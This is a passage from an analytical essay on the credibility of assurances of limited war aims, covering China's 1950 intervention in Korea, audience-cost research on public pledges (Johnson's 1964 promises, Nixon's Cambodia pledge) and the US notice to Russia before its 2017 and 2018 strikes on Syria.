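*China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited* (Kim 2016) reconstructs China's decision to intervene from Russian and Chinese documents. On 2 July, Zhou told the Soviet ambassador that Chinese soldiers disguised as Koreans would fight if the Americans crossed the parallel, and he asked for Soviet air cover. Ten days later, Mao told a North Korean officer, without mentioning the parallel, that 320,000 soldiers were ready if Pyongyang wanted them. Stalin did not take up the offer. Chinese leaders became more cautious after the Incheon landing, and on 22 September Mao told a Soviet visitor that the Americans might still accept a compromise.

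On 1 October, Stalin and the North Korean leader, Kim Il-sung, both asked for Chinese troops. Most of Mao's colleagues opposed sending them, citing a ruined economy, unfinished land reform and an army much worse armed than the Americans. The party's Politburo nevertheless agreed on 5 October to intervene, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would provide aircraft and equipment. On 11 October, Stalin told Zhou that Soviet aircraft would not be available for at least two months, and they agreed that China should stay out. Mao accepted their advice on 12 October. The next day, he and the Politburo reversed the decision, and on 19 October Chinese troops crossed the Yalu.

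### What Washington promised, and where its troops were

The table lists the main American and UN assurances after the war began. All of them were public.

| Date in 1950 | Who gave the assurance, and how | What it promised | What American forces were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Truman, in a broadcast speech | The United States did not want Taiwan, and the fleet was there to keep the island out of the war | Defending the area around Pusan, with the fleet still in the strait |
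| 7 October | The UN General Assembly, by resolution | UN forces would stay in Korea only as long as their task required | Starting to cross the parallel |
| 17 October | Truman, in a speech in San Francisco | The United States sought no territory, and its troops would stay only while the UN needed them | Two days away from the capture of Pyongyang |
| 15 November | Acheson, in public remarks | The United States had no designs on Manchuria | Advancing toward the Yalu and bombing the Korean ends of its bridges |
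| 16 November | Truman, reading a statement to reporters | The United States would not carry the war into China, and UN policy was to respect the frontier | The same as on the day before |

By the time of the September speech, recorded in the newspaper report *No War Unless Russia Wills* (Papers Past), MacArthur had made its message harder to believe. He had flown to Taipei on 31 July, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff had tried to dissuade him. Alexander's *The Korean War* describes how Chiang then announced that their talks had laid the foundations for a "joint defense" of the island. Truman had not agreed to this, but Beijing had little reason to assume that MacArthur was acting without his approval.

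By the time of the two November assurances, Chinese and American troops had fought each other and the Chinese had pulled back. American commanders were unsure how limited China's aims were. An official Army history, copied on Korean War Online's *Korean Service*, records that around the end of October General J. Lawton Collins, the Army chief of staff, thought the first Chinese crossings might be an effort to save face after Zhou's warnings. He doubted China would send enough troops to risk a serious beating, but he agreed it could become a real threat.

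Truman's statement of 16 November (transcript, Truman Library, 1950) was the most explicit of the five. He said that the United States would take "every honorable step" to keep the war from spreading, and he endorsed a draft UN resolution that promised to hold the Chinese frontier "inviolate." But he also complained that enemy aircraft were attacking from a "privileged sanctuary" behind that frontier, which was the best military argument for bombing Manchuria. UN troops would leave only after a unified and democratic government had taken control of all Korea, so the assurance protected China's territory but still meant the end of its North Korean ally. When a reporter asked whether the statement ruled out a buffer zone along the border, Truman replied that it spoke for itself.

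MacArthur's conduct weakened the promise further. In September the Joint Chiefs had instructed him to use only South Korean ground troops near the Chinese border, which would have been a visible limit. He dropped this restriction on 24 October, and American soldiers reached the Yalu on 21 November. Three days later he began an offensive meant to end the war, and the Chinese counterattacked in great force on 25 November. On 30 November Truman said in a statement that the attack had come despite "prolonged and earnest efforts" to convince China's leaders that nobody intended aggression against them (Truman Library, 1950), but most of those efforts had come after the Politburo's decision of 13 October.

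### Whether the parallel was the last chance

In 1992 the political scientist Thomas Christensen used Mao's telegrams to argue that the crossing of the parallel was decisive. In Cebul and colleagues' summary of his argument, it convinced Mao that the United States was aggressive and that war was coming whatever Washington said afterwards. If Christensen is right, the wording of Truman's November statement hardly mattered. An assurance would have had to come before 7 October, and probably only stopping at the parallel would have convinced Mao. In 1960 Allen Whiting had reached a similar conclusion about the timing. In his account, China prepared to fight only reluctantly, after the Incheon landing and the advance toward the parallel seemed to threaten its border.

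Chinese leaders' private statements in early October support part of this argument. In a draft telegram of 2 October, Mao wrote that if the Americans occupied all of Korea they would become less restrained. Three days later Peng Dehuai, whom Mao had chosen to command the Chinese force, warned the Politburo that an American army on the Yalu could find an excuse to attack at any time. Both men feared what the United States might do after it had won. Truman's statement that the United States had never intended to attack China did not address that fear, even if it was true.

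Mao's refusal on 12 October to send troops counts against Christensen's argument, because it came five days after the crossing of the 38th parallel had supposedly settled the question. It does not refute the argument, since Mao could have believed war was inevitable and still wanted to postpone it until he had air cover. He changed his mind when Stalin's terms changed, and there is no sign that anything Washington said influenced him. The refusal therefore shows that intervention was still uncertain, but it is weak evidence that a promise from Truman would have prevented intervention.

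Kim says that Mao never sent the draft telegram of 2 October, whereas other historians have treated it as a message that Stalin received. The Wilson Center's Cold War history bulletin describes a wider controversy over differences between the Russian and Chinese records of what Mao and Stalin told each other that month. If Mao never sent the draft, it can still show what he was thinking that morning, but not that he had committed China to war.

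### Reasons for war that no American promise addressed

Chen Jian's *The Sino-Soviet Alliance and China's Entry into the Korean War* (1992) places the origins of the decision earlier. It shows that party leaders were already planning for an American invasion in early 1949, when their troops were preparing to cross the Yangzi River. The Americans did not invade, but the party still treated the United States as its most dangerous enemy. Its leaders apparently gave Washington little credit for staying out, as Mercer's theory of reputation would predict.

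In his 1994 book, Chen argued that Mao also wanted to advance revolution in Asia and keep up revolutionary momentum at home. Chen thought Mao was considering intervention by late August, before the Incheon landing, to speed a North Korean victory or prevent a defeat. Some Chinese scholars put the turning point at 27 June, when the fleet order persuaded Mao that a confrontation with the United States was unavoidable. If they are right, the most useful American assurance would have concerned Taiwan and come before the end of June. Even that might not have been enough if Chen is right, because a secure border would not have given Mao a victory for the revolution.

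Other historians emphasize China's alliance with the Soviet Union. Shen Zhihua has argued that Mao sent troops without immediate air support because he wanted future Soviet protection and economic aid. According to a review published by the USC US-China Institute, Shen considered security more important than revolutionary momentum. This puts him closer to Whiting on motive, but it does not make an American assurance much more useful, because a promise from Truman not to invade Manchuria could not make Stalin trust Mao.

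Kim offers another explanation for Mao's eagerness in July and August. News of the war had caused runs on Chinese banks, panic buying and rumors that Chiang would soon return, so Mao wanted North Korea to win quickly. Kim concludes that the crossing of the parallel was not decisive. But in his own chronology, Mao cited the UN advance on 5 October when he told Peng that China had to move at once, which suggests that the crossing mattered more than Kim allows. Mao's July offer shows that he was willing to fight before any American crossed the parallel, but he may not have fought in October if the Americans had stopped there.

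Kim's account of the final decision suggests that an assurance might have worked later than Christensen's account allows. On 14 October, Mao expected that the sight of Chinese troops might halt the UN advance near a line from Pyongyang to Wonsan, across the narrow part of the peninsula. China would then keep the northern part of North Korea without a battle. Mao wrote that his troops would not attack if the enemy stayed at that line for six months, but he also wanted to use those months to train and equip them until they were clearly superior. An American halt there might have given China what it wanted, or it might only have delayed the war until the following spring.

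### Four causes of disbelief

The change in American aims is the best-documented reason for China's distrust. Chinese leaders could see from public information that Washington had abandoned its January position on Taiwan and its June objective in Korea. They could accept that Truman was sincere on 16 November and still expect Washington to abandon the next limit too.

MacArthur further weakened the credibility of American assurances, especially by going to Taipei and sending Americans to the Yalu. But Truman had ordered the fleet into the Taiwan Strait and approved the advance into North Korea. A more obedient general might have kept American soldiers away from the border, which would have made the November assurances easier to believe, but he would not have changed either of Truman's decisions.

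The lack of a trusted channel weakened Zhou's warning more than Truman's promises, because American officials could dismiss Panikkar as a tool of Beijing, while Chinese officials could read Truman's words for themselves. Direct talks might still have helped the two sides discuss a buffer zone or a stopping line, which public speeches left vague, but there were few chances to hold them. In *China's Statement to U.N. on the Illegal MacArthur Report* (1950), a telegram of 11 November, Zhou declined an invitation to discuss the intervention at the Security Council. A Chinese delegation did arrive in New York on 24 November, the day MacArthur began his offensive, but it came to discuss Taiwan.

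The claim that Mao thought war was inevitable is harder to establish, because his views shifted. It fits his offer of troops in July and the Politburo's decision in October better than it fits late September, when he was talking about a compromise and most of his colleagues opposed intervention. An assurance probably had its best chance of working in the three weeks between the Incheon landing and the crossing of the parallel. During those weeks, Washington did not promise to stop at the parallel, and American planners were already preparing to cross it.

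## Whether public pledges of limited aims bind leaders at home

Truman made his promises about China in public, so both Mao and American voters heard them. This could in principle have made them more believable, because a leader who breaks a public promise may be punished at home. Political scientists call that punishment an audience cost, and Kydd and McManus relied on it to make assurances credible in their model. If voters reliably punished broken promises, a president could reassure an enemy by publicly promising limited aims.

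### From threats to promises of restraint

Scholars first developed the idea that public statements bind leaders at home in work on threats. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a public confrontation between two leaders. At any point either of them can go to war, give in or raise the stakes further. Giving in brings an audience cost, which grows the longer the confrontation lasts.

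Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader would lose 10 by conceding and 20 by fighting, so he would rather concede. If he has publicly threatened war and voters would punish him with a further loss of 15 for backing down, he would now lose 25 by conceding, so he fights. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011) explains that the penalty gives him a reason to fight that he lacked before, as well as suggesting that he was willing to fight all along.

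The same reasoning should work in reverse, so that a leader who has publicly ruled out a wider war faces a penalty at home for starting one. But like the fear of losing a good reputation, this penalty restrains the leader only while it is larger than what he could gain by widening the war.

### What voters do when a leader breaks his word

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested the theory for threats by asking Americans about an invented crisis in which one country had invaded another. In one version, the president said he would stay out and did. In another, he threatened to intervene but then did nothing. Approval was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat, and the drop was larger if the president had escalated further before backing down. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72 percent cited the inconsistency between the president's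 words and actions.

If voters dislike inconsistency, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested this in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), using a scenario close to Tomz's and 2,226 Americans recruited online. The researchers varied what the president first said, whether he then used force, and whether he cited new information to explain a change of course. The table shows the share of respondents who approved of how he handled the crisis.

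| What the president said | What he did | Approval | Approval if he cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened to intervene | Intervened | 53% | not tested |
| Threatened to intervene | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Promised to stay out | Stayed out | 51% | not tested |
| Promised to stay out | Intervened | 41% | 51% |

Levy and colleagues measured the penalty for breaking a public commitment by comparing presidents who took the same final action. Among presidents who stayed out, approval was 22 points lower for those who had threatened to intervene. Among presidents who intervened, approval was 12 points lower for those who had promised to stay out. Breaking a promise to stay out, which they call "backing in," thus lowered approval about half as much as backing out of a threat. The margin of error for the 12-point drop runs from 4 to 19 points, so the actual penalty may be very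 small.

A president who had made a promise received 51 percent approval if he kept it and 41 percent if he broke it by intervening. A president who had made a threat received 53 percent if he carried it out and 29 percent if he backed down, so going back on his word lost him more than twice as much approval. Even the 10-point drop may overstate the effect of breaking a promise, because some respondents may have disliked the intervention itself. The experiment cannot separate the two effects because it did not include a president who went to war without first stating his plans.

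Later attempts to find the penalty for backing in have had mixed results. Quek's *Type II Audience Costs* (2017) also found that Americans punish a leader who breaks a commitment to peace. But *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), which reran Levy and colleagues' experiment in the summer of 2021, found a penalty only for backing out. Respondents were no less supportive of a president who broke his promise to stay out than of one who had behaved consistently. This suggests that the penalty for backing in may depend on the period or context. An attacker who relies on it to reassure an enemy is therefore relying on a less certain penalty than the one for backing out.

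The reasons people gave may explain why the public punishes leaders less for backing in than for backing out. In the 2014 survey, breaking either kind of commitment raised the share of respondents who thought other countries would doubt future American promises by more than 30 points. Backing out also raised the share who called the president incompetent by more than 30 points, but backing in raised it by only 8. Competence may matter a great deal to voters. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post by researchers who ran another survey experiment, attributes a 28 percent drop in approval to perceived incompetence and a much smaller drop to inconsistency. A leader who breaks a pledge of limited aims and wins the wider war may look more competent than one who keeps the pledge but leaves the job unfinished.

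### The excuse of new information

The last column of the table gives reason to doubt that a pledge will bind a leader. A president who broke his promise was as popular as one who kept it when he said that new information had shown intervention to be in the national interest and that military experts agreed. Citing new information helped even more when a president had failed to carry out a threat. In a follow-up survey, the new information and the experts' support each reduced the penalty on its own.

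Leaders can sometimes reduce the domestic damage from backing down by saying that it serves the national interest. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019) tested reactions to empty threats by Donald Trump, Barack Obama and an unnamed president. This justification helped both Trump and Obama, and even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted it from him.

Respondents may also come up with their own excuse for the president. Those who heard no explanation were 8 points more likely to assume that he had received new information when he intervened after promising to stay out than when he stayed out after promising to intervene. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may also take a promise to stay out to mean "at this time," so they do not see a later intervention as a breach.

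Once fighting has begun, an attacker's leaders usually learn things that give them reasons to revise their aims. A leader who intended a wider war from the start could cite the same reasons, and voters might find it as hard as the target does to tell him from one who pledged limited aims sincerely.

### How seldom leaders tie their own hands

Critics doubt that audience costs matter much even for threats. Snyder and Borghard searched crises since 1945 for signs of them and found hardly any. Leaders usually avoid commitments they cannot get out of, warning of "grave consequences" without saying what these will be or what would bring them about. An older study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no case of a leader using a threat to create a commitment he did not already have.

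In this account, voters care more about the policy itself than about whether a leader is consistent. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it. They discuss the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain and France confronted each other over the upper Nile. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, published his uncompromising diplomatic correspondence, which seemed to leave him no room to retreat. But the public and his cabinet were already demanding a hard line, so conceding would have hurt him politically even if he had published nothing.

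Marc Trachtenberg's *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012) reached a similar conclusion after examining about a dozen crises between great powers. It found little evidence that audience costs had been decisive in any of them. Defenders of the theory reply that such evidence is scarce because leaders who expect heavy punishment for a bluff will not bluff, so the punishment seldom occurs. This is a fair point, but leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and Snyder and Borghard argue that historians can see what happened to them afterwards. The two also suspect that surveys exaggerate the penalty by drawing attention to a broken commitment that news coverage might barely mention.

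If elected leaders suffer more for bluffing, threats by democracies should succeed more often than threats by other states. Several statistical studies had concluded that they do. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser showed in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) that the data behind those studies contained few successful threats by democracies and many disputes with no threat. In Sechser's data on compellent threats, democracies succeeded no more often than other states. This finding suggests that having to answer to voters adds little to democratic leaders' credibility with foreign governments. It does not show that voters are indifferent to broken commitments, since democracies might make harder demands or choose tougher opponents.

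Most of this evidence concerns threats, and Snyder and Borghard deliberately left promises aside, but their argument about policy also applies to promises. A pledge of limited aims should restrain a leader mainly when voters or his political opponents already oppose a wider war. They can then quote the pledge against him, though most of its force comes from their opposition. If they would welcome a wider war, he may suffer no political harm from breaking his promise.

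Audience costs also may not ease a target's fear that the attacker will change its mind, even though a penalty for breaking a promise should give the leader a reason to keep it. *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems* reports that audience costs make conflict less likely only when a commitment problem is not the main cause of the dispute. A public pledge may therefore help least when the target believes the attacker's account of its present aims but worries that those aims will change.

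### Why war weakens a promise to limit it

Pledges of limited aims are usually easy to interpret generously. Obama's 2011 promise to keep ground troops out of Libya was fairly specific, and reporters would have noticed a large American deployment there. It was harder to hold Trump to his statements that he was not seeking regime change in Iran, because bombing with another declared purpose can still bring down a government. Voters can more easily check limits on the extent or duration of force than limits on its aims, though the target of an attack may care most about the aims.

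War can also make a leader more popular when he is tempted to break his pledge. In *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970), the political scientist John Mueller described how Americans tend to rally to the president in an international crisis. The effect usually fades, but it may last long enough for him to expand the war. The theory assumes that voters will still want to punish a broken pledge once the fighting starts, but the first strike may change what they want.

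Levy and colleagues begin their article with Abraham Lincoln, who said at his inauguration in March 1861 that "there will be no invasion" of the Southern states. After Confederate forces fired on Fort Sumter in April, he wrote that he had brought in troops only to defend the capital and did not intend to invade Virginia. By late June he was meeting his generals to plan an offensive there, and on 21 July the Union army lost the battle of Bull Run. By then much of the Northern press was demanding an advance on Richmond. Lincoln's promise did little to protect him from that demand, and he won re-election in 1864 while fighting the kind of war he had ruled out.

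### Johnson's promises of 1964

Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign is a good test because he made his promises repeatedly to voters as an election approached. On the night of 4 August, after reports of North Vietnamese attacks on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, he announced air strikes on North Vietnam. He told television viewers that the response would be "limited and fitting," and added, "We still seek no wider war." He gave this assurance of limited aims as the attack began, and both the voters and North Vietnam heard it.

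Johnson had left himself some room by saying that the response would be limited "for the present." In New Hampshire that September, he said "just for the moment" he did not think Americans should do the fighting for Asians. He sounded firmer in Akron, Ohio, on 21 October, when he said he was "not about to send American boys nine or ten thousand miles away from home" to do what Asians should do for themselves. Two weeks later he won 61 percent of the popular vote against Barry Goldwater, whom many voters considered reckless about war.

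Johnson's experience in 1965 suggests that voters do not reliably punish backing in. Sustained bombing of North Vietnam began on 2 March, the first Marine combat units landed at Da Nang six days later, and by the end of the year the United States had about 184,000 troops in South Vietnam. Yet Gallup found in August that only 24 percent of Americans thought sending troops had been a mistake, and about two-thirds still approved of Johnson's performance as president. Approval of his handling of Vietnam had already risen from 42 to 72 percent in a Harris poll after the first raids, in August 1964.

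Johnson's approval later collapsed, and in March 1968 he announced that he would not run again. Reporters had been writing of a "credibility gap" since 1965, so the broken promises probably contributed. But over the same years, tens of thousands of Americans died or were wounded in a war the administration could not show it was winning. Voters would very likely have cared less about the Akron speech if the war had ended in victory in 1966.

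Johnson also feared being punished for abandoning Vietnam. In a recorded telephone call in May 1964, he suggested to Senator Richard Russell that Congress would impeach a president who did so. His campaign opponents had attacked him for doing too little there, so they were in a poor position to object when he did more. He could easily have thought that keeping the promise would hurt him more at home than breaking it.

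North Vietnam's leaders did not rely much on Johnson's pledge to limit the war, and they prepared for the possibility that the limit would not last. In the autumn of 1964 they decided to send regular army units south, hoping to win before American troops could arrive in strength. They may have expected Johnson to hold back until the election, or for longer if the South was collapsing quickly.

### When Congress writes the limit into law

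Richard Nixon faced a much less tolerant public when he sent American troops from South Vietnam into Cambodia on 30 April 1970. He said that this was not an invasion and that the troops would leave after destroying North Vietnamese bases. Protests spread across American campuses, and on 4 May National Guardsmen killed four students at Kent State University in Ohio. Within days Nixon promised that the troops would go no deeper than about 20 miles without congressional approval and would leave by the end of June, which they did.

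Nixon's 1970 pledge on Cambodia was easier to check than Johnson's because it specified how far troops would advance and when they would leave. Many voters and senators were also ready to punish him for breaking it, so a pledge should bind in a case like this. But the approaching rainy season gave him a military reason to withdraw as well, so the pledge may not fully explain why he did.

Two senators, the Republican John Sherman Cooper and the Democrat Frank Church, did not want to rely on Nixon's word alone. On 30 June the Senate voted 58 to 37 for their amendment to cut off money for American forces in Cambodia. The House of Representatives rejected it, but Congress enacted a narrower version that became law in January 1971. The law in effect made Nixon's promise enforceable by barring spending on ground combat troops or military advisers in Cambodia, "in line with the expressed intention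 of the President."

Nixon could have abandoned his promise with a private order, but lifting a legal ban on spending required votes in both houses of Congress, which foreign governments could watch. A companion ban on American ground troops in Laos also affected how the United States fought. When South Vietnamese troops entered Laos in February 1971, the American advisers who normally went with them stayed behind.

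The ban did not cover air power, and American aircraft kept bombing Cambodia until 15 August 1973, when a later law cut off funding for that too. Even after that, President Gerald Ford sent Marines and aircraft against Cambodian forces in May 1975 to recover the *Mayaguez*, relying on his constitutional powers as commander in chief. The laws of 1971 and 1973 therefore gave other governments good reason to expect no American occupation, but not to rule out American attacks.

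Legislation is also slow. Eight months passed between the invasion of Cambodia and the first ban, far too long for a target deciding overnight whether to retaliate. An attacker could avoid the delay by asking for a narrow authorization beforehand. In September 2013 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved one for strikes on Syria over its use of chemical weapons. It allowed 60 days, with one 30-day extension, and ruled out ground troops for combat. The full Senate never voted on it, because Syria agreed to give up the weapons. The Gulf of Tonkin resolution of August 1964 was much broader. It authorized Johnson to take "all necessary measures" against further aggression, and Hanoi could see that this permitted a much larger war than the one he described in his speeches.

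### Whether the target can see the penalty coming

A domestic penalty for breaking a pledge reassures the target only if the target expects that penalty. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) examined whether people expect foreign leaders to be punished at home for empty threats. In October 2025, the study asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a foreign leader demanding that the United States abandon a military base. In one version he threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and in the other he made no threat. Respondents' estimates of his approval among his own people were 28.6 points lower when he had made the empty threat.

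Respondents expected almost the same punishment whether the leader was a dictator or had won an election. They may be right, since Jessica Weeks has argued that most kinds of autocracy can generate audience costs as large as a democracy's. But people may also assume that foreigners react as they would themselves, without considering who could remove the leader. If so, they might trust a dictator's pledge too much and give an elected leader too little credit for being accountable. Because the scenario involved a threat, it is also unclear whether respondents would expect a leader to suffer for breaking a promise of restraint, which seems to bring a smaller penalty in practice.

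Officials in a crisis may not think about foreign voters at all. Snyder and Borghard draw on psychological research showing that people see an adversary as more united than it is and overlook the pressures on its leaders. Fearon uses President Kennedy's televised speech during the Cuban missile crisis as one of his main examples of a leader tying his hands, but according to Takei and colleagues, the historical evidence suggests that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, paid little attention to American domestic politics.

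A target that pays attention can check whether the pledge names a place or a date, whether the attacker's domestic opposition would criticize the leader for widening the war or for stopping too soon, and whether the legislature has limited funding for the war. In 1964 these signs gave North Vietnam good reason to doubt Johnson, and in 1970 they pointed toward an early American withdrawal from Cambodia. They are less useful to a government that fears being overthrown within weeks, because voters could not punish the attacking leader until the next election, after that government had fallen.

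## Advance notice to Russia before the 2017 and 2018 strikes on Syria

A government can check some assurances within hours. In April 2017 and again in April 2018, the United States attacked Syria to punish President Bashar al-Assad's government for using chemical weapons. Russian forces were fighting for Assad in Syria, and both times the American military contacted them before its missiles landed. Russia protested but did not fire back.

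### The deconfliction line

When Russia began bombing Assad's opponents in September 2015, an American-led coalition was already carrying out airstrikes in Syria against the Islamic State (ISIS). On 20 October the American and Russian militaries signed a memorandum on avoiding accidents in the air. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement from Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Memorandum of Understanding*, it required professional airmanship, set radio frequencies for aircrews and created a communication line on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US, Russia Sign Flight Agreement* explains that the line was a backup for crews who had trouble making contact in flight. The Pentagon kept the details secret at Moscow's request.

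The memorandum did not provide for sharing intelligence or target information. Ferdinando reported in *U.S., Russia Sign Memorandum on Air Safety in Syria* that the Pentagon also denied that signing it meant supporting Russia, and that Cook called Russia's strategy in Syria counterproductive. Both militaries wanted their pilots to return safely, so they could use the line without trusting each other's wider aims.

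### Shayrat, April 2017

On 4 April 2017 a chemical attack killed more than 80 people in and around Khan Sheikhoun, a rebel-held town. American intelligence traced the aircraft responsible to Shayrat, a Syrian air base where the Pentagon believed up to 100 Russians were present. Defense News' *The DoD's play-by-play of the Syria missile strikes* (2017) gives the official timeline of the response. The Pentagon received President Trump's order at 4:30 p.m. Washington time on 6 April. Two destroyers launched Tomahawk cruise missiles at 7:40, and 59 of them hit the base an hour later.

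*US informed Russia ahead of cruise missile strikes on Syria base* (Reuters, 2017) quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying that American officers had "multiple" conversations with Russian forces that day. According to a defense official, the officers told the Russians that missiles were coming so that the Russians would not "read the attack" wrong. McDermott (2017), in *Russian Air Defense and the US Strike on Al-Shayrat*, gives the warning time as two hours according to Russian reports and one hour according to American media. Counting back from the impact, the Russians would have heard either an hour before the launch or just as the missiles were leaving the ships. They took steps to protect their people at Shayrat, so the notice must at least have let them work out which base was in danger.

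The United States limited its contact with Russia before the 2017 strike to military channels. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Secretary of State Rex Tillerson* (2017), held that night, Tillerson said that nobody had contacted Moscow beforehand and that American officers had only followed their battlefield agreement with the Russians. The national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, added that they did this to reduce the chance of Russian casualties, not to get permission. The missiles hit aircraft, shelters, fuel, ammunition, radars and air defenses, but the Americans avoided the parts of the base where they thought the Russians were.

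Russia's foreign ministry suspended the flight-safety memorandum on 7 April, according to TASS's *Moscow suspends US-Russian memorandum on flight safety over Syria*. Its defense ministry dismissed the strike as ineffective and promised to strengthen Syria's air defenses. Suspending the memorandum made flying over Syria more dangerous for both Russia and the United States, but it was a mild response to an attack on an ally. The Russia analyst Mark Galeotti, quoted in The Moscow Times' *What Is the Syria Air Safety Agreement Russia Just Tore Up*, said Moscow might dislike the American response but was not "willing to stand in the way of it."

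Russia did not use its air defenses against the missiles, but this is weak evidence that the notice reassured anyone, because the defenses could hardly have stopped them. As McDermott explains, Shayrat is about 200 kilometers from the long-range S-400 missiles at Latakia. Tomahawks fly 50 to 60 meters above the ground, so low that the curve of the earth hides them from a distant radar. Russian specialists put the S-400's useful range against Tomahawks at about 40 kilometers. Russia's decision not to retaliate later is better evidence, though Russia had good reason to avoid a war with the United States with or without a warning.

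### Three sites, April 2018

The second strike followed a chemical attack on Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April 2018, and a week of public threats. Trump told Russia to "get ready" for missiles. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, said his forces would target any missiles that threatened Russian servicemen, and the places they were launched from. The Russian military reportedly asked the Americans for the coordinates of the expected targets, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Seeks Advanced Warning of U.S. Airstrikes in Syria, Media Reports* (2018).

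At about 4 a.m. Syrian time on 14 April, American, British and French forces fired 105 missiles at three sites in Assad's chemical weapons program. *Department of Defense Press Briefing by Pentagon Chief Spokesperson Dana W. White* (2018) records that 76 hit the Barzeh research center near Damascus, 22 hit a storage site west of Homs and seven hit a bunker a few kilometers away.

The Americans and the French described the notice differently. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that his officers had used the normal channel to clear airspace but had not shared targets or plans, "nor did we pre-notify them." In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Briefing by Secretary Mattis on U.S. Strikes in Syria*, he said that an operations center in Qatar had passed the message, and that the Russians "may not have found anything unusual" about it because the two sides exchanged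 such information every day and night. But the French defense minister, Florence Parly, said that France and its allies had "ensured the Russians were warned beforehand," according to Gulf Times' *France says targeted Syria's main chemicals research centre*. Mediapart's *France warns more strikes will meet any further use of chemical arms* carries a third account, from a source in the French presidency who told Reuters that President Emmanuel Macron had spoken to Vladimir Putin by telephone on the Friday without telling him that the strike would come that night, and that military contacts occurred once the operation had begun.

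The timing in these accounts is easier to reconcile than the content. Lieutenant General Kenneth McKenzie of the Joint Staff said that an operation like this one involves launching tankers and intelligence aircraft several hours before the missiles land. A call made after the operation had begun could therefore still have come well before the first explosion. Dunford and Parly may have been describing the same message, though he called it routine and she called it a warning. After a week of threats, a Russian officer who heard that certain airspace would be busy could have guessed why. Both governments also had reasons for their wording. Parly was explaining that France wanted to avoid escalation. The Pentagon may have wanted to avoid criticism like that it received a year earlier, when The Intercept's *Trump Surrenders Element of Surprise, Warning Russia of Planned Strike* (2017) appeared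 within a day of the attack on Shayrat. McKenzie insisted that the Russians had no "veto" over American operations.

Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said a week later that Moscow had also told the Americans where its "red lines" were, including those on the ground, and that the strikes had not crossed them (The Moscow Times' *U.S. Avoided Russia's 'Red Lines' in Syrian Airstrikes, Lavrov Claims*, 2018). Dunford said that the allies had chosen targets that reduced the risk of involving Russian forces. If both men were telling the truth, the Americans could protect the Russians without giving them a list of targets. In 2017 the Americans had needed to give a more specific warning because there were Russians on the base they were about to hit.

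Putin called the strikes aggression against a sovereign state, and Anatoly Antonov, his ambassador in Washington, said they would not be "left without consequences" (Al Arabiya's *Russian envoy warns of ‘consequences’ after US-led strikes on Syria*, 2018). But by the next morning McKenzie had seen no military response and no sign that Russia had used its air defenses. The deconfliction line, in frequent use for months before the strike, kept working afterward. Gerasimov had threatened to act only if missiles endangered Russians. Since the missiles did not, Russia could hold its fire without trusting the allies' intentions toward Assad.

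### Why Russia could believe the notice

The warning to take cover was a costly signal that the attacker wanted to spare the Russians at Shayrat. It would have spoiled a plan to kill them, whereas an attacker that wanted to spare them gave up only some surprise against the Syrians.

Acting on the warning also required little of Russia. Some soldiers might spend part of a night in a shelter unnecessarily, but taking cover could save their lives if the warning was true. Russian commanders could therefore take cover even if they thought the Americans were probably lying. By morning, the Russians could see for themselves where the missiles had landed.

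The warning to Russia gave Assad no reason to think it more likely that the United States planned a single raid rather than his overthrow. An attacker planning to overthrow him would also have wanted to keep Russia out of the fight, and probably more so than an attacker planning a single raid, because its forces would have been fighting near Russian troops for longer.

### What Assad had to go on

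The choice of targets gave Assad better evidence that the strikes had limited aims. In 2017 the Americans left Shayrat's runway alone, partly because they thought hitting it would be disproportionate and partly because they considered Tomahawks a poor weapon for damaging runways. In 2018 they attacked only sites connected with chemical weapons. Each attack also ended quickly, and no others followed in the next few days.

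American statements were less consistent. Tillerson told a briefing on the night of the Shayrat strike that American military policy in Syria had not changed, but also that the political process would ultimately lead to Assad's departure. In 2018 the Pentagon's chief spokesperson, Dana White, denied that the operation was "an attempt to depose the Syrian regime." Defense Secretary James Mattis called it "a one-time shot" for now, but Trump had said that the allies were prepared to sustain their response until Syria stopped using chemical weapons. When a reporter asked White to explain the difference, she said that the operative words were "at this time."

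The United States could not have promised never to strike Syria again without giving up its threat to respond to further chemical attacks. On 13 April 2017 Lavrov claimed that Tillerson had agreed in Moscow that the United States should not repeat the strike. The State Department replied that Tillerson had said there were no further targets but had not ruled out future action, according to *Russia, U.S. agree U.S. strikes on Syria should not be repeated* (2017). The Americans wanted Assad to believe that they would strike again if he used chemical weapons again, but not otherwise. The 2018 strike was consistent with that condition, but would have looked like a broken promise to anyone who had accepted Lavrov's version.

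### Whether the warning protected Assad's forces

Justin Bronk, an analyst at a British defense institute, thought the Russians would have passed the 2017 warning to Syria's air force at once. In RUSI's *US and Russia clash over Trump's strike on Syria* (2017), he said this would have let the Syrians move working aircraft and important equipment and prepare their defenses. If so, they still lost about 20 aircraft by the Pentagon's estimate, and even Russian media counted nine destroyed. Business Insider noted that Syrian aircraft flew from the base again within 24 hours. The runway was still intact, but it would have been even without a warning, because the Americans had not aimed at it.

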